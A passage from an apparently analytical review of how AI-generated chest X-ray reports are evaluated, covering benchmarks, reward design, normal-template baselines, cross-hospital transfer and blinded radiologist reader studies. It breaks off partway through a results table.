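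Omissions also make progress harder to measure. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, trained a VLM with RL to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A second model, which never received the image, used the checklist to judge whether a sentence such as "No pleural effusion" was correct. The checklists often left findings blank, so the result depended on how the judge treated blanks. The team tested eight judges on correct statements that a finding was absent when the checklist left it blank. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1% of these statements, MedGemma 79% and Phi-4-mini 97%.

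The choice of judge changed how much the training seemed to help. Vosoughi and colleagues measured the gain as the change in sensitivity plus specificity. With the blanks left alone, it was 3.8 percentage points according to the judge used in training and 7.0 according to MedGemma. When they filled in every blank as "absent", the gains became 6.0 and 3.1, even though the checklists came from the same X-rays and models. GREEN and CheXprompt also rely on a language model to interpret what a reference report leaves out, so their results could shift in a similar way, though this experiment didn't test them.

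### Rare findings

Fractures, for example, rarely appear in the training data. In the Stanford label test described earlier, SFT slightly improved results on fractures, but RL undid most of the gain.

Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *ChexFract*, first had to measure how rare fractures are. Standard label software found them in 77 of 2,921 Boston test reports, while GPT-4o found them in 154. The team checked every disagreement by hand. The software had missed plainly worded cases such as "There are chronic rib fractures" and had marked a fracture in some reports that ruled one out.

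MAIRA-2 reported only 7 of 154 fractures. To improve on this, researchers extracted 18,710 pairs of X-rays and fracture sentences from five public collections. They trained models that combined MAIRA-2's image encoder with Phi-3.5, a small general language model, to write only about fractures.

| Version | Fractures reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2, unchanged | 4.5% | 0.78 |
| Fracture sentences, encoder frozen | 11.7% | 0.78 |
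| Fracture sentences, encoder also trained | 37.7% | 0.84 |
| Encoder trained on fractures first, then everything trained | 51.3% | 0.78 |
| Same, with sentences in a standard template | 58.4% | 0.68 |

While the encoder stayed frozen, more text about fractures helped only a little. Training the encoder as well tripled the share of fractures reported. This suggests the original encoder hadn't learned to represent fractures well, which matters because many teams freeze the encoder during fine-tuning.

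Even the best version missed more than 40% of the fractures. The test set also inflated the precision. The published scores are consistent with a set of about 420 X-rays in which more than a third of the patients had a fracture, compared with about 5% in the full Boston test set. If 5% of patients had a fracture and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about one in four of the fractures reported by the 51.3% version would be real.

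A less specialised remedy is to weight rare findings more heavily within ordinary report training. *SURE-Med* (2025) does this by multiplying the loss for a sentence by 1.5 or 2 if it contains an uncommon disease label, but a finding that the labelling software misses gets no extra weight.

### Writing better without reading better

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet*, tested image reading and report writing separately. To test reading, they asked GPT-4o to label 300 Boston X-rays. It gave a similar mix of labels whether the patients had oedema, an enlarged heart or something else, and a statistical test showed no difference between the groups.

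In the writing task, the model received the correct labels and was asked to write an Impression. Llama-2-7B, a text-only model, did the same task after fine-tuning on a tenth of the Boston training reports.

| Model | Label F1 | RadGraph-F1 | Invented information (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from the image | 0.12 | 0.077 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, from correct labels | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.43 |
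| Fine-tuned Llama-2, from correct labels | 0.92 | 0.286 | 0.71 |

Supplying the diagnoses raised GPT-4o's label score sharply but barely changed its RadGraph-F1. The fine-tuned Llama, which received no images, scored nearly three times as high on RadGraph-F1. It also wrote the most content that nobody could infer from the input, such as references to earlier exams. Two radiologists judged the Impressions for 50 cases without knowing the source of each. They found the originals usable in all 50 cases, Llama's in 46 and those of an earlier GPT-4 vision model in 36.

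GPT-4o is now well out of date, so the study is weak evidence about today's general models. It shows that SFT alone can be very effective at teaching report writing, and that a high RadGraph-F1 can depend on how the report is written.

*CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests X-ray reading directly. It tested 14 models on questions about 2,100 Boston X-rays, covering seven common findings such as effusion and consolidation. A model first had to say whether the finding was present. It then judged whether an outline drawn around the finding was accurate, corrected the outline if necessary, and answered questions about the finding's location, spread and severity, and which side was worse. Six medical experts reviewed the outlines and questions.

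Choi and colleagues also ran a version in which a wrong answer at one step didn't affect the next. The table gives results from that version for some of the larger models. The final column is the share of cases in which the model got all the descriptive questions right.

| Model | Type | Finding present? | Location | Severity | All descriptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | General | 90.0% | 57.2% | 79.8% | 35.3% |
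| Gemma4-31B | General | 88.5% | 64.7% | 65.9% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | General | 92.2% | 56.1% | 45.6% | 16.0% |
| Lingshu-32B | Medical | 89.9% | 41.0% | 48.2% | 7.8% |
| Hulu-Med-32B | Medical | 91.4% | 39.8% | 42.1% | 4.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 76.8% | 30.7% | 35.8% | 4.0% |

The best medical models were as good as the general ones at identifying whether a finding was present, but much worse at describing it. The five open general models averaged 21% in the final column, and the five open medical models averaged 4%. Almost every model was little better than chance at judging the outlines. Several of the medical models probably trained on the collection these X-rays come from, which should have helped them.

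Choi and colleagues conclude that medical training may teach text patterns at the expense of visual skill. The result fits that explanation, but the general and medical models also differ in other ways. The general models are mostly newer, and two of the five medical models are much smaller, at 4 and 7 billion parameters. Some of the failures also look like trouble with the format. MedGemma1.5-4B labeled every normal X-ray as having a finding, yet it scored 67% on the first question because two-thirds of the X-rays did have one. A fairer test, which the study didn't run, would compare one general model's benchmark results before and after fine-tuning on reports.

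Estimating sizes by eye is another weak point. Ranjit and colleagues gave an untuned general model, Qwen3-VL-4B, images with the organs marked and asked whether the hearts were enlarged. It labelled about 80% of normal hearts as enlarged, but only 7% when it could use software to measure the heart and chest. The true labels may be based on similar measurements, which would favour the software.

### Rewarding fewer errors

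Reinforcement learning can address the equal weighting of words, because it scores the whole report. In the method used for UniRG-CXR, the model writes 16 reports for each X-ray, a program scores them all, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

Liu and colleagues ran this in two steps of one pass each. The reward in the first step was

R₁ = 0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × SembScore + 0.377 × RadGraph-F1

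with weights taken from RadCliQ. They list BLEU among their targets as well, but give no weight for it. The second step added a reward for having few errors. The paper describes the combination in words, and the simplest reading is

R₂ = R₁ + 0.5 × 1/(1 + E)

where E is the number of errors that CheXprompt counts. The second step also has a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.03, for drifting away from the word probabilities that the model had after the first.

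Liu and colleagues put the error count in the second step to keep the gains from the first and to stop the model from exploiting the language-model judge. The formula suggests another reason. Going from four errors to three adds only 0.025 to the reward, while going from one to none adds 0.25, so the signal is weak until the model makes few mistakes. The formula also gives little reward for improving the worst reports.

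The ablations support the two-step design, at least on 1/RadCliQ. Combining everything in one step without the penalty scored 4.9% lower than the full method, and using two steps without the penalty scored 2.4% lower. Training with a different language-model judge as the reward scored 0.77, against 1.23 for the full method. But 1/RadCliQ is close to what the first step optimizes, so these comparisons provide little evidence about clinical errors.

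CheXprompt's error count did fall steadily during training, but it was part of the reward. The better evidence comes from the four radiologists who judged reports against the image. Their counts of clinically significant errors per report were:

| Model | False statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| MedVersa | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| UniRG-CXR | 0.29 | 0.88 |

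UniRG-CXR made 41% fewer false statements than GPT-5 but only 10% fewer omissions. A reward based on reference reports would be expected to produce this gap, because those reports also omit findings. In one published example, UniRG-CXR wrote only "Small right pleural effusion" and "Right lung opacity". A radiologist counted six significant omissions, including a left effusion, an enlarged heart and a feeding tube.

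The radiologists didn't rate the SFT-only version of UniRG-CXR, so the study shows that the finished model makes fewer errors than its competitors but not how much of the difference is due to the reward.

### Rewards based on the image

A reward that compares the report with the X-ray could, in principle, give credit for a correct finding that the reference omits. Bose and colleagues built one for their model, VALOR. After a first stage with text rewards, they used a separate, frozen medical model to measure how well each candidate report matched the X-ray. They ranked the candidates, giving the best match a score of 1 and the worst 0, and combined this with the text reward:

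R = (1 − λ) × text reward + λ × image rank

Values of λ around 0.5 worked best. With λ = 1, training failed to converge. Because the score is a rank, the best of several poor reports still receives the highest possible score.

On the Boston reports, adding the image reward raised the label F1 from 61.9 to 63.7 and GREEN from 0.26 to 0.29. Most of the improvement in GREEN came earlier, when it rose from 0.10 after SFT alone to 0.26. On the Indiana reports, the image reward added 1.4 points to the label F1 and 0.02 to GREEN. These are small gains on automatic scores, and no radiologist counted errors. The paper also reports VALOR's BLEU score on the Boston data as 13.5 in one comparison and 24.3 in another, so the exact figures are uncertain.

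### Separate outputs for findings

Ranjit and colleagues changed the supervised stage as well. CARE-X has the usual language model plus three small extra networks, called heads, which use the language model's internal state. One predicts whether an abnormality is present, one whether a tube or line is misplaced, and one draws boxes around findings. Each head has its own loss, so a missed abnormality adds to the total no matter how few words it takes up in the report. The two classification heads use focal loss,

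−(1 − p)^γ log p

where p is the probability that the head gave the correct answer and γ is a positive constant. When p is already high, the first factor shrinks the loss towards zero, so the many easy normal cases don't swamp the few abnormal ones.

CARE-X gave more accurate text answers about abnormalities and located findings better than an otherwise identical model without heads. The classification head also addresses the problem of the discarded 30%, because it gives a probability, so the hospital can choose the threshold. In a test on abnormality labels, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered sensitivity from 94% to 86% and raised specificity from 66% to 81%.

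The team then applied reinforcement learning, using BERTScore, RadGraph and GREEN as the reward for reports. The table compares the model's Findings before and after this stage.

| Test set | GREEN (in the reward) | RaTEScore (not in the reward) | SembScore (not in the reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.351 → 0.388 | 0.584 → 0.607 | 0.439 → 0.468 |
| Indiana | 0.548 → 0.630 | 0.589 → 0.702 | 0.521 → 0.653 |
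| Stanford | 0.282 → 0.306 | 0.541 → 0.579 | 0.448 → 0.418 |
| ReXGradient | 0.492 → 0.506 | 0.618 → 0.653 | 0.536 → 0.563 |

RaTEScore improved everywhere, so the gains weren't limited to the scores used in training, but SembScore, which compares disease labels, fell on the Stanford reports. Ranjit and colleagues also point to CRIMSON, which wasn't in the reward. The final model beat its competitors on CRIMSON in all four test sets, but there is no CRIMSON score for the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this metric whether reinforcement learning reduced errors.

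The team tested rare findings on 1,047 X-rays from Narayana Health, a hospital network in India. Five serious conditions each appeared in 2.6% to 5.2% of them. The classification head, tested before RL, detected 62% of fractures, compared with 41% for CheXOne and 5% for MedGemma. But it wrongly flagged 36% of patients without a fracture, compared with 10% for CheXOne, so most of its advantage over CheXOne came from a lower threshold for flagging fractures.

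CARE-X did much better on pneumoperitoneum, free air in the abdomen that often means a perforated bowel. The published likelihood ratios imply that it detected about 89% of cases with a false-alarm rate of about 6%, while MedGemma detected none. The team chose the thresholds using the same patients it tested on, so the results are somewhat better than they would be in practice. The test also used the head's answers, so it doesn't show whether CARE-X's written reports would mention the same findings.

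## Benchmarks across hospitals and between normal and abnormal studies

Most of the results so far come from teams testing their own models on two or three public datasets. Shared benchmarks score many models on the same exams in the same way, and the largest cover dozens of hospitals. Zhang and colleagues launched the ReXrank leaderboard in 2024 partly because they considered MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection most models train on, a poor test of how well a model performs with unfamiliar patients and reporting styles.

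### Twenty-four models on exams from 67 sites

*Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes an open challenge that the ReXrank team ran from December 2024 to March 2025. It compares the eight models that teams submitted with the 16 already on the leaderboard. Each model wrote the Findings section for 10,000 private exams from 67 US sites (the ReXGradient test set) and for smaller public test sets from Boston, Indiana and Stanford. Most of the 24 are purpose-built radiology models, and all are old by the standards of late 2026.

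According to the paper's abstract, less than 45% of the best models' reports are error-free. This figure covers only the abnormal exams in the private set, and "error-free" means without significant errors. The paper also counts reports without any "actionable" error. Far fewer reports meet this stricter standard, so "actionable" evidently covers a broader class of errors.

| Model | Normal exams, no significant error | Abnormal exams, no significant error | Abnormal exams, no actionable error |
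|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 89.0% | 43.3% | 11.7% |
| CXRMate-ED | – | 43.1% | 13.0% |
| MAIRA-2 | 92.0% | 42.0% | 10.8% |
| MoERad-IU | 90.2% | 38.1% | – |

Models do worse on abnormal exams partly because these exams give them more chances to be wrong. If a report has to get three findings right, and the model gets each one right 75% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a report with no errors is 0.75³, or 42%. So a model can make at least one error in more than half of its reports on abnormal exams and still be right about most individual findings.

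The mix of patients then decides the headline figure. If p is the share of abnormal exams, MedVersa's overall share of reports without a significant error is

(1 − p) × 0.89 + p × 0.43

That comes to 80% at an outpatient clinic where 20% of X-rays are abnormal and 52% on a ward where 80% are abnormal, even though the model and its skill are the same in both places.

Automatic scores also depend on the mix of normal and abnormal exams. Averaged over the models, 1/RadCliQ was 40–50% higher on normal exams than on abnormal ones. MoERad-IU, trained on the small Indiana collection, had the best 1/RadCliQ of all 24 models on the private set (1.02) because it scored 2.06 on the normal exams. On the abnormal exams it scored 0.76 and ranked 13th on FineRadScore, in which a language model corrects a report line by line and grades how serious each correction is.

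### Differences between sites

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models separately at 30 of the sites. MAIRA-2 came first at eight and rarely fell below sixth. MedVersa came first at several but 17th, 19th and 20th at three others, and CXRMate ranged from first to 21st.

Ranks exaggerate these swings. On the whole private set, the top eight models scored between 0.466 and 0.475 on the inverse of FineRadScore, so a tiny change in score can move a model many places. The rankings also don't adjust for each site's share of abnormal exams. The paper suggests that training on diverse data made MedVersa and MAIRA-2 more consistent than Libra, but in its site rankings Libra is among the steadiest models and MedVersa is among the more variable ones.

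Three small purpose-built models provide better evidence on unfamiliar hospitals. Each was entered in two versions, one trained on Boston reports and one on Indiana reports. The table gives 1/RadCliQ, where higher is better.

| Model | Trained on | Boston test | Indiana test | 67-site test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoERad | Boston | 0.73 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| MoERad | Indiana | 0.64 | 1.92 | 1.02 |
| CvT2DistilGPT2 | Boston | 0.72 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
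| CvT2DistilGPT2 | Indiana | 0.61 | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| VLCI | Boston | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| VLCI | Indiana | 0.60 | 1.38 | 0.89 |

On every metric except FineRadScore, the version of a model trained on a hospital's reports did better on that hospital's test. This advantage is partly a matter of style. On FineRadScore, which depends less on wording, the Indiana version of MoERad led only slightly on the Indiana test (0.587 against 0.579), and the Boston version of CvT2DistilGPT2 beat the Indiana version.

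All three Boston versions also scored higher on the Indiana reports than on reports from their own hospital, because the Indiana exams are mostly normal and easy to score well on. Many teams train on Boston reports and test on outside ones. *CCS* (2026), which presents a method for choosing the best of several generated reports, does this with Indiana and Stanford. Musinguzi and colleagues did the same with their version of Qwen3-VL, which had a RadGraph-F1 of 0.279 in Boston and 0.365 in Indiana. They conclude that the gains from their training carry over to a new hospital. That may be right, since the model also outscored MAIRA-2 in Indiana (0.271), but scoring higher in Indiana than in Boston is no evidence for it.

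### Counting errors finding by finding

RadMatch, the September 2026 method from Corbière and colleagues, counts errors instead of scoring similarity, and its records let users trace each error to a sentence. It works in three stages, each run mainly by a language model.

1. The model splits the reference and the generated report into single findings, including normal ones. It marks each as normal or abnormal, records the side, any change and any measurement, and assigns an urgency tier: critical, urgent, notable or routine.
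2. It pairs findings that concern the same structure and the same abnormality, even if the two reports disagree about whether the abnormality is present. One finding can pair with several, so "bilateral effusions" matches a right and a left effusion.
3. Fixed rules and the model grade each pair on ten attributes, such as location, severity and certainty. A difference that would change the patient's management is major.

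In the earlier invented case, the reference describes a small left apical pneumothorax and Report A says there is none. The two statements form a pair with opposite status. Pneumothorax is in the critical tier, so Report A has one significant error, which its correct statements about the heart and pleura can't offset. Report B, which calls the pneumothorax "tiny", would have no significant errors.

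Every tier except routine counts as significant. A negative finding can also be significant if it answers the doctor's question. If the reference doesn't mention an abnormality, RadMatch treats the abnormality as absent, so a generated report that mentions it gets an error.

Radiologists audited the method's decisions on 60 exams, mostly CT. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors, but agreed less with its ratings of significance. Of 100 errors rated significant, they kept 75 and downgraded 25, and they upgraded 10 others, so the published counts are probably a little high. The counts also depend on the language model used. On the 200 ReXVal reports, the average count ranged from 1.40 to 1.62 errors per report among the models that agreed best with radiologists.

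### A report written without the image

Corbière and colleagues compared ten chest X-ray models, none of them an untuned general model, with a fixed normal report, which they call the template. For Boston, they took the normal Findings text that radiologists had most often repeated word for word (1,136 times in 62,101 normal training reports), removed one sentence, and submitted the result for every patient. The table shows significant errors per report for some of the models, with the Boston errors split by type.

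| Report | Indiana, all | Boston, missed or contradicted | Boston, unsupported or misstated | Boston, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-2 3B (purpose-built) | 0.47 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| CheXOne (purpose-built) | 0.44 | 1.48 | 0.78 | 2.27 |
| MAIRA-2 (purpose-built) | 0.37 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 2.28 |
| Normal template | 0.38 | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (medical) | 0.62 | 1.78 | 0.84 | 2.62 |
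| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 0.39 | 1.95 | 0.82 | 2.77 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 0.94 | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 |
| Empty report | 0.65 | 2.86 | 0 | 2.86 |

The best result was 0.37 errors per report in Indiana and 2.08 in Boston, but most of this more than fivefold difference comes from the patients. Boston's patients came from the emergency department and the wards, and their exams had more significant findings. An empty report misses all of these findings, so its row gives their number, which was 0.65 per exam in Indiana and 2.86 in Boston. Dividing by those numbers gives 0.57 errors per significant finding in Indiana and 0.73 in Boston.

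On the Indiana data, no model was statistically better than the template, which averaged 0.38 errors without using the X-ray. About half of the significant findings there are negatives that answer the doctor's question, and the template gets many of those right. A model's average of 0.37 errors on this data is therefore almost no evidence that it can read an X-ray.

In Boston, three purpose-built models beat the template, which is the same report for every patient. CheXagent-2 missed 1.03 fewer findings per report than the template and added 0.58 more unsupported ones, for a net gain of about 0.45. MedGemma 27B missed 0.39 fewer but added 1.17 more, so it did worse than the template.

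This comparison gives missed and false findings equal weight, which is debatable because a radiologist can fairly easily delete a false finding from a draft but may not notice a missing one. If an unsupported finding counted half as much as a missed one, all ten models except MedGemma 27B would beat the Boston template. With equal weights, most of the models leave a radiologist with more to correct than a stock normal report would, even though the best of them find about half of the significant findings.

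### Hospitals left out of training

Liu and colleagues ran the largest published transfer test of a fine-tuned general model. They trained a version of UniRG-CXR, their fine-tuned Qwen3-VL model, without any Indiana data, then scored it on the Indiana test set and on 11,815 exams from a private collection of US inpatient and outpatient facilities. The private set is the cleaner test because the Indiana reports have been public for a decade and other models may have trained on them.

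| Model | RadGraph-F1, Indiana | RadGraph-F1, private set | Change | 1/RadCliQ, private set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 0.288 | 0.195 | −32% | 1.11 |
| MedGemma | 0.245 | 0.154 | −37% | 0.92 |
| MedVersa | 0.238 | 0.154 | −35% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.217 | 0.135 | −38% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.232 | 0.124 | −46% | 0.71 |

UniRG-CXR led on both sets, with a 1/RadCliQ 36% above the next-best model's on the Indiana set and 21% above it on the private set. Someone who saw only UniRG-CXR's scores might have attributed its lower RadGraph-F1 on the private set to unfamiliar hospitals. But all five models dropped by at least 32% on that metric, including the two GPT models, which had no dedicated radiology training and so had not been tuned to any hospital's reports. The private reports must therefore be harder to match.

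The main gap in this evidence is that UniRG-CXR had reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and Liu and colleagues don't give scores on these two sets for a version with SFT alone. They argue that SFT makes models absorb the phrasing of their training hospitals and that their reinforcement learning corrects this. The ReXrank results fit the first claim, since models scored better on data from their training hospitals, but testing the second would require the SFT-only scores.

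They also compared the model's results by patients' sex, age and race on the Stanford test set, found no statistically significant differences, and concluded that the model performs equitably. But among women, 1/RadCliQ was 1.13 for white patients and 0.92 for non-white patients, a difference about as large as UniRG-CXR's lead over MedGemma on the private set. This difference could be due to chance, but the test set's 200 exams are too few to rule out a real gap.

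### Exams with an earlier study

In a separate test on Boston patients, Liu and colleagues gave each model the new image along with the previous image and report, when available. The baseline was an unchanged copy of the previous report. GPT-5 sorted the exams by the changes the radiologist reported, and the table gives 1/RadCliQ for each group.

| Change since the last exam | Copy of old report | GPT-5 | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | UniRG-CXR |
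|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| New finding | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.35 |
| Worse | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| Better | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| First exam, nothing to copy | – | 0.79 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

GPT-5 and MedGemma barely beat the copied report in any category. At the fifth visit and later, the copied report scored 0.90, GPT-5 0.92 and MedGemma 0.94. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models rely on the old report as a shortcut. Similar scores are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. The copied report has an advantage on this metric because a radiologist at the same hospital wrote it in the hospital's usual style, while GPT-5 writes in its own. A better test would keep the old report, swap in another patient's new X-ray, and check whether the model's text changes.

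The copy also scored a surprisingly high 0.82 on patients who had got worse, only 12% below its score on patients with no change. Yet its report is wrong about the worsening, which is what the doctor most needs to know. A model can evidently do well on this benchmark without being good at describing change.

UniRG-CXR led GPT-5 by 0.44 on first exams, which have no earlier exam to compare against, and by 0.34 to 0.51 in the other categories. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from writing better reports in general, with little sign of a special skill at comparing exams.

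### General models without radiology training

GPT-4o was again the only general-purpose entry in the ReXrank challenge. It ranked 22nd of 24 by inverse FineRadScore on both the private and Boston sets, and 19th on the Indiana set. It was closer to the others on GREEN, which counts errors. Its GREEN score on the private set was 0.497, ahead of the purpose-built models RGRG (0.487) and CheXagent (0.241).

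A general model's score depends heavily on how a team runs it. On the Indiana test set, GPT-4o had a 1/RadCliQ of 0.71 in the challenge and 1.09 in a later evaluation by Liu and colleagues. The test seems to have been nearly the same, because MedVersa scored 1.46 in one and 1.48 in the other. The difference must come from the prompt, the settings or a newer version of GPT-4o, and it is about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and MedVersa in Liu's results. A fine-tuned model has learned the expected format, but a general model has to get it from the prompt, so an untuned model's low score may partly reflect how little effort the testers put into prompting it.

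The newest frontier model with report scores in these benchmarks is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It scored slightly higher than GPT-4o in Indiana (1.12 against 1.09) and on the Boston exams with earlier studies (0.86 against 0.82), and slightly lower on the private set (0.71 against 0.76). In September 2026, Musinguzi and colleagues tested a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, without fine-tuning, and it got the low scores described earlier.

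The RadMatch paper uses GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only as judges that compare two texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested on CheXpercept's X-ray questions and described findings far better than the medical models did, but it didn't write reports there. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a commercial developer of radiology models, argues that general-purpose models fail on complex cases because they lack dense domain knowledge. The CheXpercept results make that less certain for recent models. Running the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models on the ReXrank test sets with a careful prompt would be cheap, and until someone publishes those results, GPT-5's results are a dated estimate of how well untuned models perform.

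### The radiologist's text as the answer key

All of these benchmarks treat one radiologist's report as the truth. Neither the ReXrank challenge nor RadMatch includes a second radiologist's report on the same X-rays, so it is unknown how many "errors" a competent human would make against the same reference. The number would not be zero, since in the study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues, nearly a third of the original reports failed when other radiologists checked them against the image.

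Small gaps between models are especially sensitive to this. On the Boston test, MedGemma 1.5 4B made about 0.08 more errors per report than the normal template, and it made 0.84 unsupported or misstated claims per report. If a tenth of those claims were acceptable, the two would tie. About a twentieth would be enough if they were real findings that the radiologist had left out, since the template would have missed them too. That is quite plausible, because the re-read Stanford X-rays showed a finding in 7% to 20% of cases where the report didn't mention it.

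Errors of this kind also tend to favour fine-tuned models. A general model that mentions a mildly enlarged heart loses points if the radiologist didn't think it worth recording, while a model trained on that hospital's reports has learned to leave it out. And if both the radiologist's report and the model's omit a small lung nodule, none of these benchmarks counts an error, even if a later CT scan shows the nodule.

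## Blinded comparisons with radiologists' own reports

Reader studies can score a competent radiologist's reports on the same X-rays, which the benchmarks don't do. The organisers mix the original reports with the generated ones and ask other radiologists to judge both against the image, without telling them who wrote which. The original reports' scores serve as a baseline for interpreting a result such as "70% acceptable", which is hard to interpret alone because radiologists also reject many of each other's reports.

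Few reader studies include this baseline, and most of those that do tested purpose-built models.

### MAIRA-X at the Mayo Clinic

The most detailed comparison is in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), which tested MAIRA-X. This model follows the design of MAIRA-2 but has a larger language model and was trained on 2.4 million Mayo Clinic studies, more than ten times as many as MIMIC-CXR contains. It was trained with ordinary SFT, using one pass through the data and no reinforcement learning. Its results are therefore a good guide to what SFT can achieve with a very large hospital archive, but not to what SFT would do for a general-purpose model.

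The model receives the current frontal and lateral images, the previous frontal image and report, and the reason for the exam. It writes only the Findings section. Before training, GPT-4o cleaned the radiologists' reports and moved anything that appeared only in the Impression into the Findings.

The reader study used 600 exams from 2023 at the Mayo campus in Rochester, where the clinic plans to introduce the model first. Half matched the mix of patients expected there. Every exam in the other half showed at least one line or tube, and the team deliberately included rare and misplaced devices. The readers were six radiologists with 5 to 29 years of experience after residency and three residents. Two of the experienced radiologists and one resident read each report.

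Readers saw the current and previous X-rays with one report at a time, and didn't know whether a person or the model had written it. They could change, delete or add sentences, and they marked each error as critical or minor. Critical errors were those that could affect the patient's care, such as missing a large effusion. The team told readers to ignore style. It dropped 39 exams with missing or invalid ratings, which left 561 exams and 1,683 ratings of each kind of report.

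| Result | Original reports | MAIRA-X reports |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Acceptable as written | 84.6% | 79.3% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one sentence to correct | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Errors of any kind per report | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The radiologists' reports did better on every row. The gap in critical errors was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.9, p = 0.006). Omissions account for most of the difference in quality. They were 4.7 points more common in the generated reports, while sentences that needed correcting were only 1.3 points more common.

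The paper's abstract also compares the share of acceptable sentences, which was 97.4% for MAIRA-X and 97.7% for the radiologists. This measure makes the two look closer than they are, because most sentences in a report are routine and sentences the model left out presumably aren't counted. An earlier version of the paper, *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, called the critical error rates comparable. The current version reports the same rates but describes the model's as slightly higher.

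### What the senior review changed

Some of the errors that readers marked as critical were false alarms, which blur the comparison. Let e be the share of reports that really have a critical error, d the share of those that a reader catches, and f the share of reports that a reader marks without good reason. The observed rate is then roughly

r = d × e + f

If f is about the same for both kinds of report, it cancels out of the difference between them but moves their ratio closer to 1.

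The three most senior radiologists reviewed every case that at least one reader had marked as critical, and settled each one by majority vote.

| Reports with a critical error | Original | MAIRA-X | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 3.0% | 4.6% | 1.6 points | 1.5 |
| After senior review | 1.2% | 3.1% | 1.9 points | 2.6 |

The review lowered both error rates by similar amounts (1.8 and 1.5 points), so the difference between them barely changed while the ratio rose sharply, as the formula predicts. The difference means that in a department reading 1,000 X-rays like these, about 19 more generated drafts than original reports would contain a critical error, though a radiologist checking the drafts might catch many of them. The ratio is better for judging whether the model is as careful as a radiologist, and 2.6 is far from parity. But the ratio is uncertain, because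 the radiologists' 1.2% error rate comes from only about seven of 561 exams.

The readers, the original reports and the training data all came from the Mayo Clinic, so it isn't clear from this study how well MAIRA-X would do elsewhere. Automatic scores suggest that it would do worse at a different hospital. On the Boston test reports, MAIRA-X had a ROUGE-L of 0.20, which rose to 0.41 after one pass of training on other Boston reports. RadFact's precision, which depends less on wording, rose from 0.53 to 0.61. Much of the improvement evidently came from learning the local style, which the Mayo readers were told to ignore, but the clinical content also improved.

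### Missed pneumothorax and misplaced lines

The study also gives a breakdown of the errors, which GPT-4o sorted into categories. The paper lists the ten most common categories as percentages. For critical errors, the percentages fit totals of 58 marks on the original reports and 94 on the generated ones, which gives these approximate counts:

| Subject of the critical error | Original reports | MAIRA-X reports |
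|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 4 | 17 |
| Position of a central line | 6 | 14 |
| Opacity | 11 | 14 |
| Mass or nodule | 3 | 6 |
| Presence of a line or tube | 2 | 5 |
| Position of a breathing tube | 5 | 5 |
| All critical errors | 58 | 94 |

Pneumothorax accounts for 13 of the 36 extra errors. The numbers are small, and an error that two readers marked counts twice. But pneumothorax was also among the findings that SFT barely improved in the small general model tested on Stanford X-rays, and here the problem remains after training on about two million studies.

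Lines and tubes made up 43% of critical errors and 32% of minor ones, though MAIRA-X handles many aspects of them well. The team used GPT-4o to extract each device's type, tip location, side and change since the last exam from the generated report and the radiologist's, then compared the results. MAIRA-X had an F1 score of 0.86 on change since the last exam, against 0.77 for MAIRA-2. It also counted devices more accurately, with the largest gain over MAIRA-2 in patients who had three or more.

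The model was weakest at reporting misplaced devices. Only 7.7% of the devices in the Mayo reports are misplaced, so a model that always wrote "in good position" would be right about 92% of the time but miss every misplaced device. The team showed the model each example of a misplaced device twice during training, which helped but didn't solve the problem. When they used the readers' corrected reports as the reference, the generated reports still scored lower than the originals on misplacement. Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check the position of every line and tube on the image, regardless of the draft. Doing so removes some of the benefit of a draft for intensive care patients, who have the most devices.

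### Acceptance and ranking

A model can also do better than radiologists on one question and worse on another in the same study. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025) tested AIRead, a purpose-built model trained on 8.8 million X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals. Four radiologists judged three reports for each of 2,145 X-rays: one from AIRead, one from a radiologist and one from GPT-4V, a general model that had not been fine-tuned.

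| Result | AIRead | Radiologist | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader would sign it without changes | 70.5% | 73.3% | 29.6% |
| Most common place in the ranking | First (60.0%) | Second (54.7%) | Last (73.6%) |

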